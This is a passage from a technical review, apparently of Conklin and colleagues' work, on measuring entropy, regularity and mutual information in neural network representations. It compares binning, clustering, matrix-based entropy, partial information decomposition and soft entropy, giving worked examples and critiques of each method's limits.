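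The results are weaker evidence that the languages are compositional. Conklin and Smith treat good generalisation as the sign of compositionality because they hold that a language could not generalise without it. Kharitonov and Baroni dispute that premise, so accuracy on new meanings cannot settle the disagreement. The small network with the freest word order provides better evidence. Even its signals tended to put the verb first, then the subject, then the object, so parts of the signal did correspond to parts of the meaning.

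Regularity strongly predicted accuracy on the hard test early in training, but the relationship later disappeared. Conklin and Smith infer that a language has to be regular enough to generalise, after which more regularity doesn't necessarily help. They acknowledge that regular languages may also be easier for the receiver to learn, but doubt this explains the pattern, since the language keeps changing as the receiver learns it. No run had an average variation below 0.43, so the experiment provides little evidence about highly regular languages.

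Researchers have taken up part of this criticism. Bailey and colleagues still recommend topographic similarity and generalisation as the standard measures of compositionality, but want versions of topographic similarity that allow for synonyms and free word order.

### Longer signals and smaller alphabets

Conklin and Smith applied similar measures to transformers by turning vectors into signals. They divided each coordinate's range into intervals and treated each interval as a letter, so a vector with 256 coordinates became a signal of 256 letters.

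In the signalling game, larger networks were less regular, as expected, but larger transformers compressed their representations more per dimension. Conklin attributes the difference to signal length. Larger networks in the game had more capacity, but their signals were still limited to six characters. In a transformer, the vectors are the signal, and a larger hidden layer makes them longer.

A longer signal can use a smaller alphabet. Three letters from an alphabet of 26 can distinguish the 15,625 meanings in the game, while a binary code needs 14 digits, because 2¹³ is only 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Each binary digit is easier to read, though. If a coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, 26 evenly spaced levels are 0.08 apart, so an error of just over 0.04 can turn one level into the next. With only two levels, at −1 and 1, the error must exceed 1. Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, whose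 operators only need to tell dots from dashes. Late in training, updates to a network's parameters behave largely like random noise, and Conklin and Smith suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions to withstand it.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 14-digit code uses about 95% of the available strings, so one wrong digit would usually produce another valid meaning. A code needs more digits than the minimum to correct errors. Wider gaps between levels also help only if the noise doesn't grow with them, and Conklin and Smith's estimate cannot show this because it rescales every coordinate to its own observed range. Entropy can also fall because most vectors crowd into one of many levels, rather than because there are a few well-separated levels. Conklin and Smith present the idea as an interpretation and did not test it by adding noise to the vectors of small and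 large models.

The parallel with human memory has also become less convincing. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that larger models and more data are enough to make standard networks generalise compositionally, as long as the training examples cover the space of tasks well. Tight capacity limits may help people generalise, but networks do not seem to need them.

### How far the comparison goes

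Conklin and Smith describe their measures as "grounded in linguistic theory". How well grounded they are depends on how closely the vectors resemble the forms of a language and the labels resemble its meanings.

Vectors differ from the signals in the signalling game, where the receiver gets only the characters and two signals with the same characters are identical. The next layer of a transformer receives the exact vector, and the intervals exist only in the researcher's analysis. The "letters" also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose half of the vectors lie at (−1, 0) and half at (1, 0). The first coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit and the second 0, so the average is 0.5 bits. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both coordinates take two values and the average is 1 bit, although the points are as far apart as before. Conklin and Smith's estimate is invariant to shifting or stretching individual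 coordinates but not to rotation, although they describe it as invariant to linear transformations.

Conklin answers that using language as an example of a mapping is "distinct from claiming that other mappings are themself a language", and that nothing in the approach requires symbols. This position is more cautious than calling representations a language, and easier to defend. Entropy needs only a distribution over cells, so the basic measures apply even without symbols. The alphabet explanation is harder to defend because it relies on coordinates behaving like letters.

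The designers of the signalling game knew every meaning because they had written them all. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so the analyst has to choose the labels. Conklin mostly uses tokens, pairs and triples. These are forms rather than meanings, so they do not show that "couch" and "sofa" mean the same thing. They also miss much of syntax. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", which lies outside the three-token label "the cabinet are". The game's measures of word order and entanglement came closer to syntax, but they required known roles such as subject and object.

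Conklin replies that the method accepts any labels, and Conklin and Smith used parts of speech as well as tokens. Conklin also proposes adding labels, such as the language of a text, to reduce the residual. That would help, but the method would still miss any feature that nobody thought to label.

The comparison with language is a good reason to measure how much representations vary within a label and overlap between labels, but not to treat high regularity as good. Conklin stresses that languages need variation to express differences in context. The signalling game results do not support maximising regularity either. The small networks had the most regular languages but the lowest average accuracy on the hard test, although accuracy did not correlate significantly with size.

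## Why measured information depends on how finely one looks

The calculations so far have used vectors sorted into cells, although a network computes exact vectors. Using the exact vectors would make the measures useless, because the mutual information between a network's input and its representations would be infinite or constant, whatever the network had learned.

### Information without cells

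A trained network is normally deterministic, meaning that the complete input fixes the vector. If X is that input, and not just a label such as the current token, H(Z|X) is 0, and so

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z)

Suppose the input can be any number between 0 and 1 and the network halves it. Reading the output to 11 binary places gives the input to 10 places, which is 10 bits of information. Reading 101 places gives 100 bits. The exact output has infinitely many places, so the mutual information between input and output is infinite.

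Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that this happens in feed-forward networks for almost every choice of weights, as long as the input distribution has a continuous part. Their theorem covers many common activation functions (the functions that turn a neuron's summed inputs into its output), including the S-shaped sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and the leaky ReLU, which consists of two rising straight lines. By contrast, ten neurons that can each output only 0 or 1 have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combined outputs, so together they carry at most 10 bits.

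Text is discrete, so the information in a language model is finite, but this doesn't help much. Take a sample of N distinct inputs, all equally likely, and suppose no two of them get the same vector. There are then N different vectors, each with probability 1/N, and

I(X;Z) = H(Z) = log₂ N

When a network keeps 10,000 equally likely inputs distinct, every layer carries 13.3 bits of information about the input, both before and after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that networks with strictly increasing activation functions keep distinct inputs distinct for all but a negligible set of weights. This holds even when deeper layers have fewer neurons, because arbitrarily fine differences between vectors can hold the information. Computers round numbers, but eight neurons with 8 bits each have 2⁶⁴ possible outputs,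 or about 10¹⁹, so few of the 10,000 inputs would share an output unless the network mapped them very close together.

The same argument applies to labels. If every context has its own vector, the vector identifies the context, and the context determines the token. H(X|Z) is then 0, so disentanglement is exactly 1. The same is true for bigrams, parts of speech, and even an arbitrary label such as whether the context has an even number of letters. An untrained network would also score 1 on all of them.

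Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) recognized part of this problem in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They observed that randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They proposed adding a little noise, for instance by reading a neuron's sigmoid output as a probability. For the hidden layers, however, they sorted the outputs into bins and reported information that rose and fell during training, changes that in a deterministic network must come from the binning.

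### What the bins pick up

A single neuron shows how. Suppose four equally likely inputs give outputs of 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85, and that training moves these to 0.11, 0.14, 0.86 and 0.89. The exact outputs carry 2 bits both times. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins gives a different answer for each number of bins:

| | 2 bins | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
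| After training | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With ten bins, information halves. With two or a hundred, nothing happens.

Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin size on the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used, which has 4,096 possible inputs. With large bins, the mutual information curves rose and fell over training. As the bins shrank, every curve approached 12 bits, the entropy of the inputs. The changing curves are wrong as estimates of mutual information, but their error depends systematically on how closely the vectors cluster.

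To make mutual information meaningful, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron, both during and after training. If a layer's vectors for two inputs are much closer together than β, the noise makes the inputs hard to tell apart. The mutual information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this noise, which is also passed on to later layers, with the noise or bins in earlier work, which were only part of the measurement.

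Their smallest example has one tanh neuron and four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all the outputs coincide and carry no information. As the weight grows, the outputs separate and information rises. But tanh flattens out near −1, so the three outputs of the first class approach that value one after another and start to merge. Information dips twice as they do, at around 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. If the three merged completely, the neuron would carry only 0.81 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. With much larger noise, the three outputs are never distinguishable, so information only rises. The size of the noise therefore affects the result much as the size of the bins does.

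The larger network showed the same pattern. In a layer of three neurons, information grew until epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and began to fall at around epoch 80, as inputs of the same class bunched together in the corners of the space. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped the neurons from saturating. Both the tight clusters and the fall in information disappeared. In these noisy networks, binned entropy differed in value from the true mutual information but followed the same trends. This is good evidence that binned estimates track clustering. There is a separate dispute over whether such clustering is a general feature of training and whether it helps a network generalise.

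Moderate noise did little harm. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on its validation images without noise, 51 with β = 0.1 and 86 with β = 0.2, but 2,200 with β = 0.5. Estimating the information is difficult because the number of samples needed by any good estimator of this kind grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one plot of their small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, though Goldfeld and colleagues found by trial that 4 million were enough. A language model has thousands of coordinates per layer. Its developers didn't train it with this noise, so adding noise later would again be a choice about measurement.

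### Is clustering the right thing to measure?

Conklin and Smith accept this criticism of binning. They reply that their conclusions depend only on how evenly vectors spread or how tightly they cluster, so they want a measure of clustering.

The reply is good, and it has a stronger justification than the one they give. Exact mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation, even one that scatters the members of tight, well-separated clusters all over the space. Amjad and Geiger argue that it therefore cannot capture whether a representation is robust to small disturbances or allows simple decisions. Measuring how a space is laid out requires a quantity that changes with the layout, and so requires some scale at which two vectors count as the same.

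The binned value is also a real mutual information, between the label and the cell. By the data processing inequality, it cannot exceed the information about the label in the exact vector. A fall in the binned value during training means that inputs have moved closer together on the scale of the cells, but the network may still be able to tell them apart.

But the choice of scale remains a weakness. In a noisy network, the noise level β limits what later layers can distinguish. Bin size imposes no such limit, so the next layer may easily separate two clusters that fall into the same bin. A trend that appears across a wide range of bin sizes is therefore much more convincing than one found at a single size.

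### Why not use differential entropy?

Continuous variables have an entropy of their own, called differential entropy, which replaces the sum over cells with an integral over the probability density f:

h(Z) = −∫ f(z) log₂ f(z) dz

Differential entropy doesn't require dividing the space into cells, but it depends on the scale of the values and can be negative. For a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the range is 0 to 2, and falls to −1 bit if the range is 0 to 1/2. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, doubling the length of every vector adds 4,096 bits, although the vectors' relative arrangement stays the same.

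This is why Conklin and colleagues reject it, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that differential entropy is not the true continuous counterpart of Shannon's entropy. The connection between the two explains the odd behaviour. For narrow bins of width w,

H(binned Z) ≈ h(Z) − log₂ w

As w shrinks, the last term grows without limit. Dropping that term leaves the differential entropy, whose value depends on the units used because w has units. Conklin and colleagues also object on practical grounds that nobody knows how the vectors in a language model are distributed, so a researcher would first have to fit a density to them, which takes time and builds in assumptions about the distribution's shape.

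Jaynes's objection has less force against mutual information than against entropy. Doubling every vector adds the same amount to h(Z) and h(Z|X), so the difference h(Z) − h(Z|X) doesn't change. Goldfeld and colleagues rely on this, since their estimator subtracts one differential entropy from another. The subtraction works only because of the noise. In a deterministic network, each complete input produces a single vector, whose differential entropy is −∞, so the mutual information becomes infinite again.

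### Counting vectors in cells

Methods for choosing the cells differ mainly in whether they divide the whole space or one coordinate at a time.

In *joint binning*, a cell is a combination of intervals, one for each neuron. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 intervals, so a layer with three neurons has 30³ = 27,000 cells. They passed all 4,096 inputs through the network, recorded which cell each one reached, and calculated the entropy from the counts. A layer with 12 neurons has about 5 × 10¹⁷ cells, so most inputs have a cell to themselves unless the outputs cluster tightly.

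Using fewer intervals doesn't solve this. Goldfeld and colleagues tried just two per neuron on the network for handwritten digits, and each layer's entropy stayed close to the logarithm of 10,000, the number of images, throughout training. Yet the entropy of most single neurons in the third layer gradually fell. The activations were clustering, but there were too many joint cells for the layer's entropy to reflect it.

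*Dimension-wise binning*, which Conklin and Smith used to turn coordinates into letters, treats each coordinate separately. It averages the entropies of all D coordinates, each cut into N equal bins between its lowest and highest values:

H_dw(Z) = (1/D) Σ_d [ −Σ_n p_d(n) log p_d(n) ]

Here p_d(n) is the share of vectors whose coordinate d falls in bin n. There are N × D bins instead of N^D. The estimate is sensitive to outliers because they set the range. If ten bins cover values from −1 to 1, a single vector with a value of 19 stretches each bin to a width of 2, and all the other vectors fall in the first bin.

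Counting also tends to underestimate entropy when there are few samples. Suppose two vectors fall at random into two equally likely bins. Half the time they share a bin, and the estimated entropy is 0. Otherwise it is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. The *Miller–Madow correction*, which Conklin and Smith use, compensates by adding

(m − 1) / 2N_s nats

where m is the number of occupied bins and N_s the number of samples. In the example, the correction raises the average estimate to 0.68 bits.

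Rare labels have the largest errors because they have the fewest vectors. The correction reduces this bias, but it is zero for a token that occurs once, because its single vector occupies only one bin.

*Clustering* derives the cells from the data. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. The approach comes from work on evaluating image generators. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) pools features of real and generated images, sorts them into 20 clusters, and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. Because the algorithm has a random element, the procedure averages the results of several runs.

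Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, applied clustering to transformers because joint binning was not feasible for layers of 512 neurons. At each layer, they sorted 5 million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces into 10,000 clusters. They did this for models with the same architecture and data but different tasks: predicting the next token, translating, and filling in tokens that had been hidden or replaced.

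In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one rose. In the translation model, information about the current token fell much less. In the model that filled in tokens, information about the input token first fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to reconstruct the token. The results are plausible because each pattern suits its task. Still, Voita and colleagues call estimation from finite samples in such spaces challenging, and they checked their findings with other methods, based on correlations between sets of vectors.

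Conklin tested the counting methods on samples from 1,000 random normal distributions, whose differential entropy has an exact formula, and used the bin widths to convert the binned estimates to the same quantity. Binning generally underestimated the entropy, especially in higher dimensions, while clustering tended to overestimate it. Clustering was fairly accurate but slow, because the algorithm has to run to completion for every estimate.

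### Entropy from similarities

Another family of measures avoids cells altogether. It starts from the similarities between inputs. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, put the vectors for N inputs into the rows of a matrix Z and calculate the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ, whose entries are the dot products of all pairs of vectors. They then take the eigenvalues λᵢ of K. Each eigenvalue is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one principal direction, and dividing by the sum of all the eigenvalues, tr(K), turns these amounts into shares. *Matrix-based Rényi entropy* treats the shares as probabilities:

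S_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) × log Σᵢ (λᵢ / tr(K))^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is the version Skean and colleagues mostly use. Two vectors of length 1 are enough to show how it works.

| Angle between the vectors | Shares | Entropy (α → 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical) | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| 60° | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 90° | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 bit |
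| 180° (opposite) | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |

A higher α gives small shares less weight. At α = 2, the pair at 60° has an entropy of 0.68 bits instead of 0.81. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier study that applied the same measure to language models, wrongly describes the opposite effect.

The opposite vectors in the bottom row of the table have an entropy of 0, even though they are as far apart as two vectors of length 1 can be, because they lie on the same line and this entropy measures how evenly the vectors use different directions. A thousand well-separated clusters along that line would also have an entropy of 0. Shifting the whole set can change the entropy too. Adding (10, 10) to the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) lowers their entropy from 1 bit to about 0.02 bits, because both now point in almost the same direction, although the distance between them is unchanged. Rotating the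 space has no effect on this entropy, though it can change a dimension-wise estimate.

Matrix-based entropy also does not estimate the mutual information between input and representation. Skean and colleagues state a theorem that this mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the representation, which they interpret as matrix-based entropy. Taken literally, this cannot be right for deterministic networks. With 10,000 distinct inputs and 1,000-dimensional vectors, the mutual information is 13.3 bits, but matrix-based entropy cannot exceed log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, because the vectors have at most 1,000 independent directions.

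Matrix-based entropy is a convenient measure of how many directions a model uses, and researchers have applied it widely to language models. Skean and colleagues calculate it both for the tokens within a prompt and for the average vectors of many prompts. They find that it dips markedly in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, but changes less from layer to layer in BERT, which fills in hidden tokens. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies the measure to the vectors that some reasoning models compute in place of written steps. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* uses it in training. In an experiment with GPT-2, alternating between ordinary learning and compression halved matrix-based entropy and improved the prediction loss by 4.8%.

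*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses the measure to choose layers for speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. Because the first layer also has high entropy, the method considers only layers in the second half of the model. The values for single layers also don't show which set of layers would work well together.

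### What separate coordinates cannot show

Measuring one coordinate at a time can miss information that the coordinates carry only in combination. For example, if the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely and each is labeled by whether its two bits differ (the exclusive-or function), neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it.

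| | Entropy of all vectors | Entropy once the label is known | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second coordinate | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both together | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Among the vectors whose bits differ, (0, 1) and (1, 0), each coordinate is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the same is true among the vectors whose bits match. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label, so dimension-wise regularity is 0 bits, even though the two together determine the label.

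Conklin and Smith acknowledge that their estimate has trouble with dependencies between dimensions, and mention that they could apply it to pairs or larger sets. Using pairs would detect the exclusive-or, but would require computing 32,640 entropies for a vector with 256 coordinates. It would still miss the three-bit version, in which the label indicates whether the number of ones is odd, because any two of the three bits are as random within each label as they are overall.

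Matrix-based entropy has the same limitation because it depends only on relationships between pairs of coordinates. If the bits take the values −1 and 1, subtracting the average entropy within each label from the overall entropy gives 1 bit of information when there are two coordinates but 0 when there are three. Joint binning gives 1 bit in both cases.

Averaging over coordinates can also hide a strong but local signal. If one coordinate out of 256 records a two-valued label perfectly and the others carry no information about it, dimension-wise regularity is 1/256 of a bit, the same as if every coordinate carried 1/256 of a bit about the label. Conklin and Smith point out that a researcher can find such a signal by looking at the coordinates individually.

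*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes how several variables share information about a target. For two coordinates, it divides the information into four parts: information unique to the first, information unique to the second, *redundant* information available from either, and *synergistic* information available only from both together. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an encrypted message and its key, which together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

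Ordinary mutual information cannot separate these parts. For a target T and coordinates S₁ and S₂,

I(T; S₁,S₂) − I(T;S₁) − I(T;S₂) = synergy − redundancy

For the exclusive-or, subtracting each coordinate's information from the joint information gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit of synergy. But if the coordinates share one bit about the target redundantly and hold another synergistically, the joint information is 2 bits and each coordinate has 1 bit, so the difference is 0, as though there were neither redundancy nor synergy. Two coordinates give three mutual informations but four unknown parts, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed several, and they do not all give the same results.

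From the decomposition, Ehrlich and colleagues calculate *representational complexity*, the average number of neurons that someone must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the target:

C = (1 / I(T;S)) Σ Π(α) m(α)

Π(α) is the amount of information in part α, and m(α) is the smallest number of neurons needed to obtain it. C is 1 when all the information can be read from single neurons. For an exclusive-or of two neurons with eight levels each, C is 1.89. The expected value is exactly 2, and Ehrlich and colleagues attribute the difference to their definition of redundancy.

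They then trained small image classifiers in which each neuron could take only a few values. As with Goldfeld's noise, this keeps the information finite because the limit is part of the network rather than the measurement. In a digit classifier with layers of five neurons, representational complexity fell during training and from one layer to the next. By the end, single neurons revealed most of the information about the digit. If large language models behaved the same way, dimension-wise estimates would miss little, but results from such small layers are weak evidence about layers with thousands of neurons.

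Checking this directly isn't currently possible, because five neurons require 7,579 parts and six require more than 7.8 million. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest merging neurons into groups, and prove that for groups of d neurons the true complexity lies between the value for the groups and d times that value. Dividing a layer of 4,096 neurons into five groups makes the upper limit about 819 times the lower one, which is too loose to be useful.

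### How many samples the cells require

Joint cells can reveal joint codes, but only if there are enough vectors to fill them. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested how quickly a sample becomes too small as the vectors get longer. They generated 1,000 random vectors of independent bits and calculated the entropy from how often each combination occurred. They repeated this 20 times for each length from 1 to 20 bits.

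The true entropy grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The estimates were close to it at first, but were too low from about 7 or 8 dimensions and levelled off at log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, because by then almost every vector had a combination of its own. For 20 fair bits, the true entropy is 20 bits, but no set of 1,000 samples can give an estimate above 10 bits.

Following earlier theoretical work, Nothnagel and Geiger recommend that the number of samples grow almost as fast as the square of the number of cells. By this rule, about 800 samples are enough for 2⁷ cells, or seven binary neurons, and 10,000 samples for 2¹⁰ cells, or ten. They could therefore study only the smallest layers of their binary networks. One earlier study had used 60,000 samples for layers of 20 binary neurons, which have about a million cells. Another had examined neurons with 8-bit outputs, where a layer of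 eight would require about 10³⁵ samples. A network that uses few of its possible outputs needs fewer samples, but nobody knows in advance how many it uses.

An estimate close to log₂ N is a warning sign that the sample size may be limiting it, but it can also be correct. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used all 4,096 possible inputs, so a value of 12 bits was correct and showed that the cells kept every input apart. By contrast, a sample of 10,000 passages is a tiny part of all possible text, so a value of 13.3 bits reflects the sample size and would rise if the sample grew.

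The rule also applies to each label separately. With fifty bins per coordinate, each label needs roughly a hundred vectors, so a token that occurs ten times has too few even when the full set has plenty. Voita and colleagues had enough vectors overall for their 10,000 clusters, but only about 5,000 per word on average, which is enough if a word's vectors fall into a few clusters but not if they spread over thousands. Their estimates of the information about a token are therefore most likely to be too high where its vectors are most scattered. If vectors scatter more in the upper layers of the next-token model, the true loss of information about the current token would be steeper than they measured.

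## Soft entropy: a faster estimate from directions and reference points

*Soft entropy* uses a small set of random directions instead of cells, which are too numerous to fill in a wide layer and slow to find by clustering. Conklin introduced it in the thesis, and Conklin and colleagues use it for all their measurements of large language models. The method divides each vector's weight among all the directions, with most of it going to those nearest the vector's own. The calculation is quick and needs only one pass through the data, but it ignores how long the vectors are and captures only roughly where they point.

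### The algorithm

Take N vectors from one layer, each with d coordinates.

1. Scale every vector z to length 1, so that it lies on the surface of a sphere: z̄ = z / ‖z‖.
2. Draw n *reference points* w₁, …, wₙ at random from the same sphere.
3. Take the cosine between each vector and each reference point, z̄ · wᵢ. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
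4. Divide the cosines by a *temperature* ε and apply a *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1: qᵢ(z) = exp(z̄ · wᵢ / ε) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ · wⱼ / ε).
5. Average the shares over all the vectors: pᵢ = (1/N) Σ qᵢ(z).
6. Compute the entropy of these averages and divide by its maximum: 𝓗(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.
7. Repeat for every layer and average the results.

To get mutual information, average the shares in step 5 over only the vectors with a given label, and subtract the resulting entropies, weighted by label frequency:

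I(X;Z) = 𝓗(Z) − Σ p(x) 𝓗(Z|x)

The temperature ε controls how evenly a vector's weight is divided among the reference points. As ε approaches zero, the nearest reference point gets all the weight, and the method becomes ordinary counting in cells. A higher temperature removes the hard borders between cells. For example, if there are two reference points, at 0° and 90°, counting would put vectors at 44° and 46° in different cells. With ε = 0.5, the softmax gives the first vector shares of 0.51 and 0.49 and the second 0.49 and 0.51, so the method treats them as almost the same. The estimate also changes smoothly as vectors move, so a training procedure could in principle adjust a network to raise or lower it.

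### A worked example

Here are four vectors in two dimensions, two for "the" and two for "bank". To keep the arithmetic simple, the four reference points lie at the compass points instead of being chosen at random, and ε is 0.5.

| Vector | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", (3, 0) | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| "the", (1, 0) | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| "bank", (0, 2) | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
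| "bank", (−1, 0) | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| Average of all four | 0.418 | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.082 |

The first vector points due east, so its cosines are 1, 0, −1 and 0. Dividing by 0.5 gives scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 0.14 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 9.52 gives the shares in the first row.

The bottom row has an entropy of 1.82 bits out of a possible 2, so the efficiency is 0.91. The average of the two rows for "the" has an entropy of 1.05 bits, and the average of the two rows for "bank" has an entropy of 1.53 bits. The mean of these two entropies is 1.29 bits, so the mutual information is 1.82 − 1.29 = 0.53 bits, or 0.26 after dividing by log₂ 4.

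Assigning each vector entirely to its nearest point would have given 1 bit of information, because the nearest point always identifies the token. Soft assignment therefore loses about half of the information in this case. It also adds entropy. The two vectors for "the" point in exactly the same direction, yet the softmax gives them an entropy of 1.05 bits instead of 0. No set of labels could explain this part of the residual.

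The method has two advantages over binning one coordinate at a time. First, reference points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the sphere, so no axis has special status, and rotating the whole space affects the estimate no more than drawing new points. Second, each cosine uses all the coordinates, so soft entropy can detect some joint codes. An exclusive-or example uses the vectors (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), labelled by whether their signs match. With four reference points on the diagonals and ε = 0.5, the estimate is 0.26 bits of the 1 bit present. With the points on the axes it is zero, so the draw of points can matter when there are few of them. In a wide layer where thousands of other coordinates also vary, two coordinates hardly change the cosines, and a code of this kind would be much harder to detect.

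### Why the temperature has to depend on width

Cosines between random directions get closer to 0 as the number of dimensions, d, grows. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for methods that estimate the dimension of data, gives their average as 0 and their average square as 1/d, based on their known distribution. The typical size of a cosine is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.09 in a layer with 128 dimensions and 0.014 in one with 5,120.

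In the thesis, Conklin multiplied all cosines by 100, which is equivalent to a fixed temperature of 0.01. The models range in width from 128 to 5,120, so this temperature produced very different amounts of blur across them.

| Width d | Standard deviation of scores at ε = 0.01 | Calibrated ε for 100 points | Standard deviation of scores after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8.8 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
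| 768 | 3.6 | 0.012 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 0.0051 | 3.0 |
| 5,120 | 1.4 | 0.0046 | 3.0 |

When scores differ by about 8.8, nearly all the weight goes to one point, since e^8.8 is more than 6,000, while a difference of 1.4 spreads the weight widely. If a layer collapsed so that every vector pointed the same way, its efficiency with the thesis's 50 points would be below 0.2 at a width of 128 and about 0.8 at a width of 5,120. A wide layer would look well spread out even if it had learned nothing, so whole-layer entropies computed at a fixed temperature are of little use for comparing models of different widths.

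Conklin and colleagues fix this by choosing ε separately for each width. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the average shares from an even distribution. For n points this divergence is log n − H, so it runs from 0, when the weight is even, to log n, when one point has all of it. *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (2026), which studies how to spread vectors evenly, derives the same relationship for continuous distributions on a sphere, where minimising the divergence from uniform is equivalent to maximising entropy.

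In the continuous version, the softmax corresponds to replacing each vector with a cloud of directions centred on it, known as a von Mises–Fisher distribution. The more the vectors bunch together, the further the combined cloud is from uniform, and the extreme case is a single cloud, when they all coincide. Conklin and colleagues set the temperature so that the divergence in this extreme case equals log n, the largest value that n points can express. In a space with many dimensions, the divergence of a single cloud from uniform is approximately 1/(2dε²). Setting this equal to log n and solving for ε gives their formula:

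ε ≈ 1 / √(2d log n)

Here the logarithm is natural. In practice they use more exact bounds on the divergence, which remain numerically stable in wide layers.

The effect on the scores is easy to work out. A cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and step 4 divides it by ε, so the scores have a standard deviation of

(1/√d) × √(2d ln n) = √(2 ln n)

The width cancels, so with 100 points the value is √9.21 ≈ 3.03 whether the layer has 128 dimensions or 5,120. Transformers make a similar correction in the opposite direction when computing attention. They divide the dot products by √d because the unscaled products grow with width.

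The calibration also determines how small a difference in direction the method can detect. If two vectors are a small angle of θ radians apart, their scores at a random reference point typically differ by about √(2 ln n) × θ. With 100 reference points, this difference reaches 1 when θ is about a third of a radian, or 19 degrees. Vectors much closer together than that get similar shares, so the method barely distinguishes them.

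### Cutting wide layers into equal pieces

Before the calibration existed, Conklin used *subspace entropy* to compare models of different widths. This method splits each vector into blocks of 32 coordinates, applies the estimator to each block with 32-dimensional reference points, and averages the results over blocks and layers. A 128-dimensional layer has 4 blocks and a 5,120-dimensional layer has 160, but every block has 32 dimensions, so a fixed temperature has the same effect on each.

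Subspace entropy measures the spread within a typical block of the vector's coordinates, while whole-layer entropy measures the spread of the complete vector. A large model's complete vectors can be widely scattered even when their blocks are tightly bunched. In the earlier code, where a label depends on whether two signs match, if the two coordinates are in different blocks, neither block contains any information about the label, and the average over blocks misses it entirely. The choice of axes matters here too, because a rotation can mix coordinates from different blocks.

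Conklin acknowledges that cutting a layer into subspaces may break dependencies between dimensions, but believes the effect is relatively small. Herests this partly on tests with sample distributions, which cannot establish how trained networks distribute their information. Where both measures are available, whole-layer entropy with a calibrated temperature is better for comparing widths, and subspace entropy is a useful second measure.

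### Tests against known answers

Conklin tested soft entropy on the same kind of random normal distributions used for binning and k-means clustering, with 1,000 distributions for each setting. The settings covered 16 to 256 dimensions, 10 to 100 cells or reference points, and different numbers of samples.

| Method | Direction of error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Too low, especially in many dimensions | Least accurate |
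| Soft entropy | Between the other two | Better than binning; best of the three with only 100 samples |
| k-means clustering | Tends to be too high | Slightly better than soft entropy, particularly in many dimensions |

These results look reassuring, but they test soft entropy less directly than they seem to. The comparison relied on converting each discrete entropy to a differential one, by dividing the probability of each cell by the cell's width inside the logarithm:

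D = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / widthᵢ)

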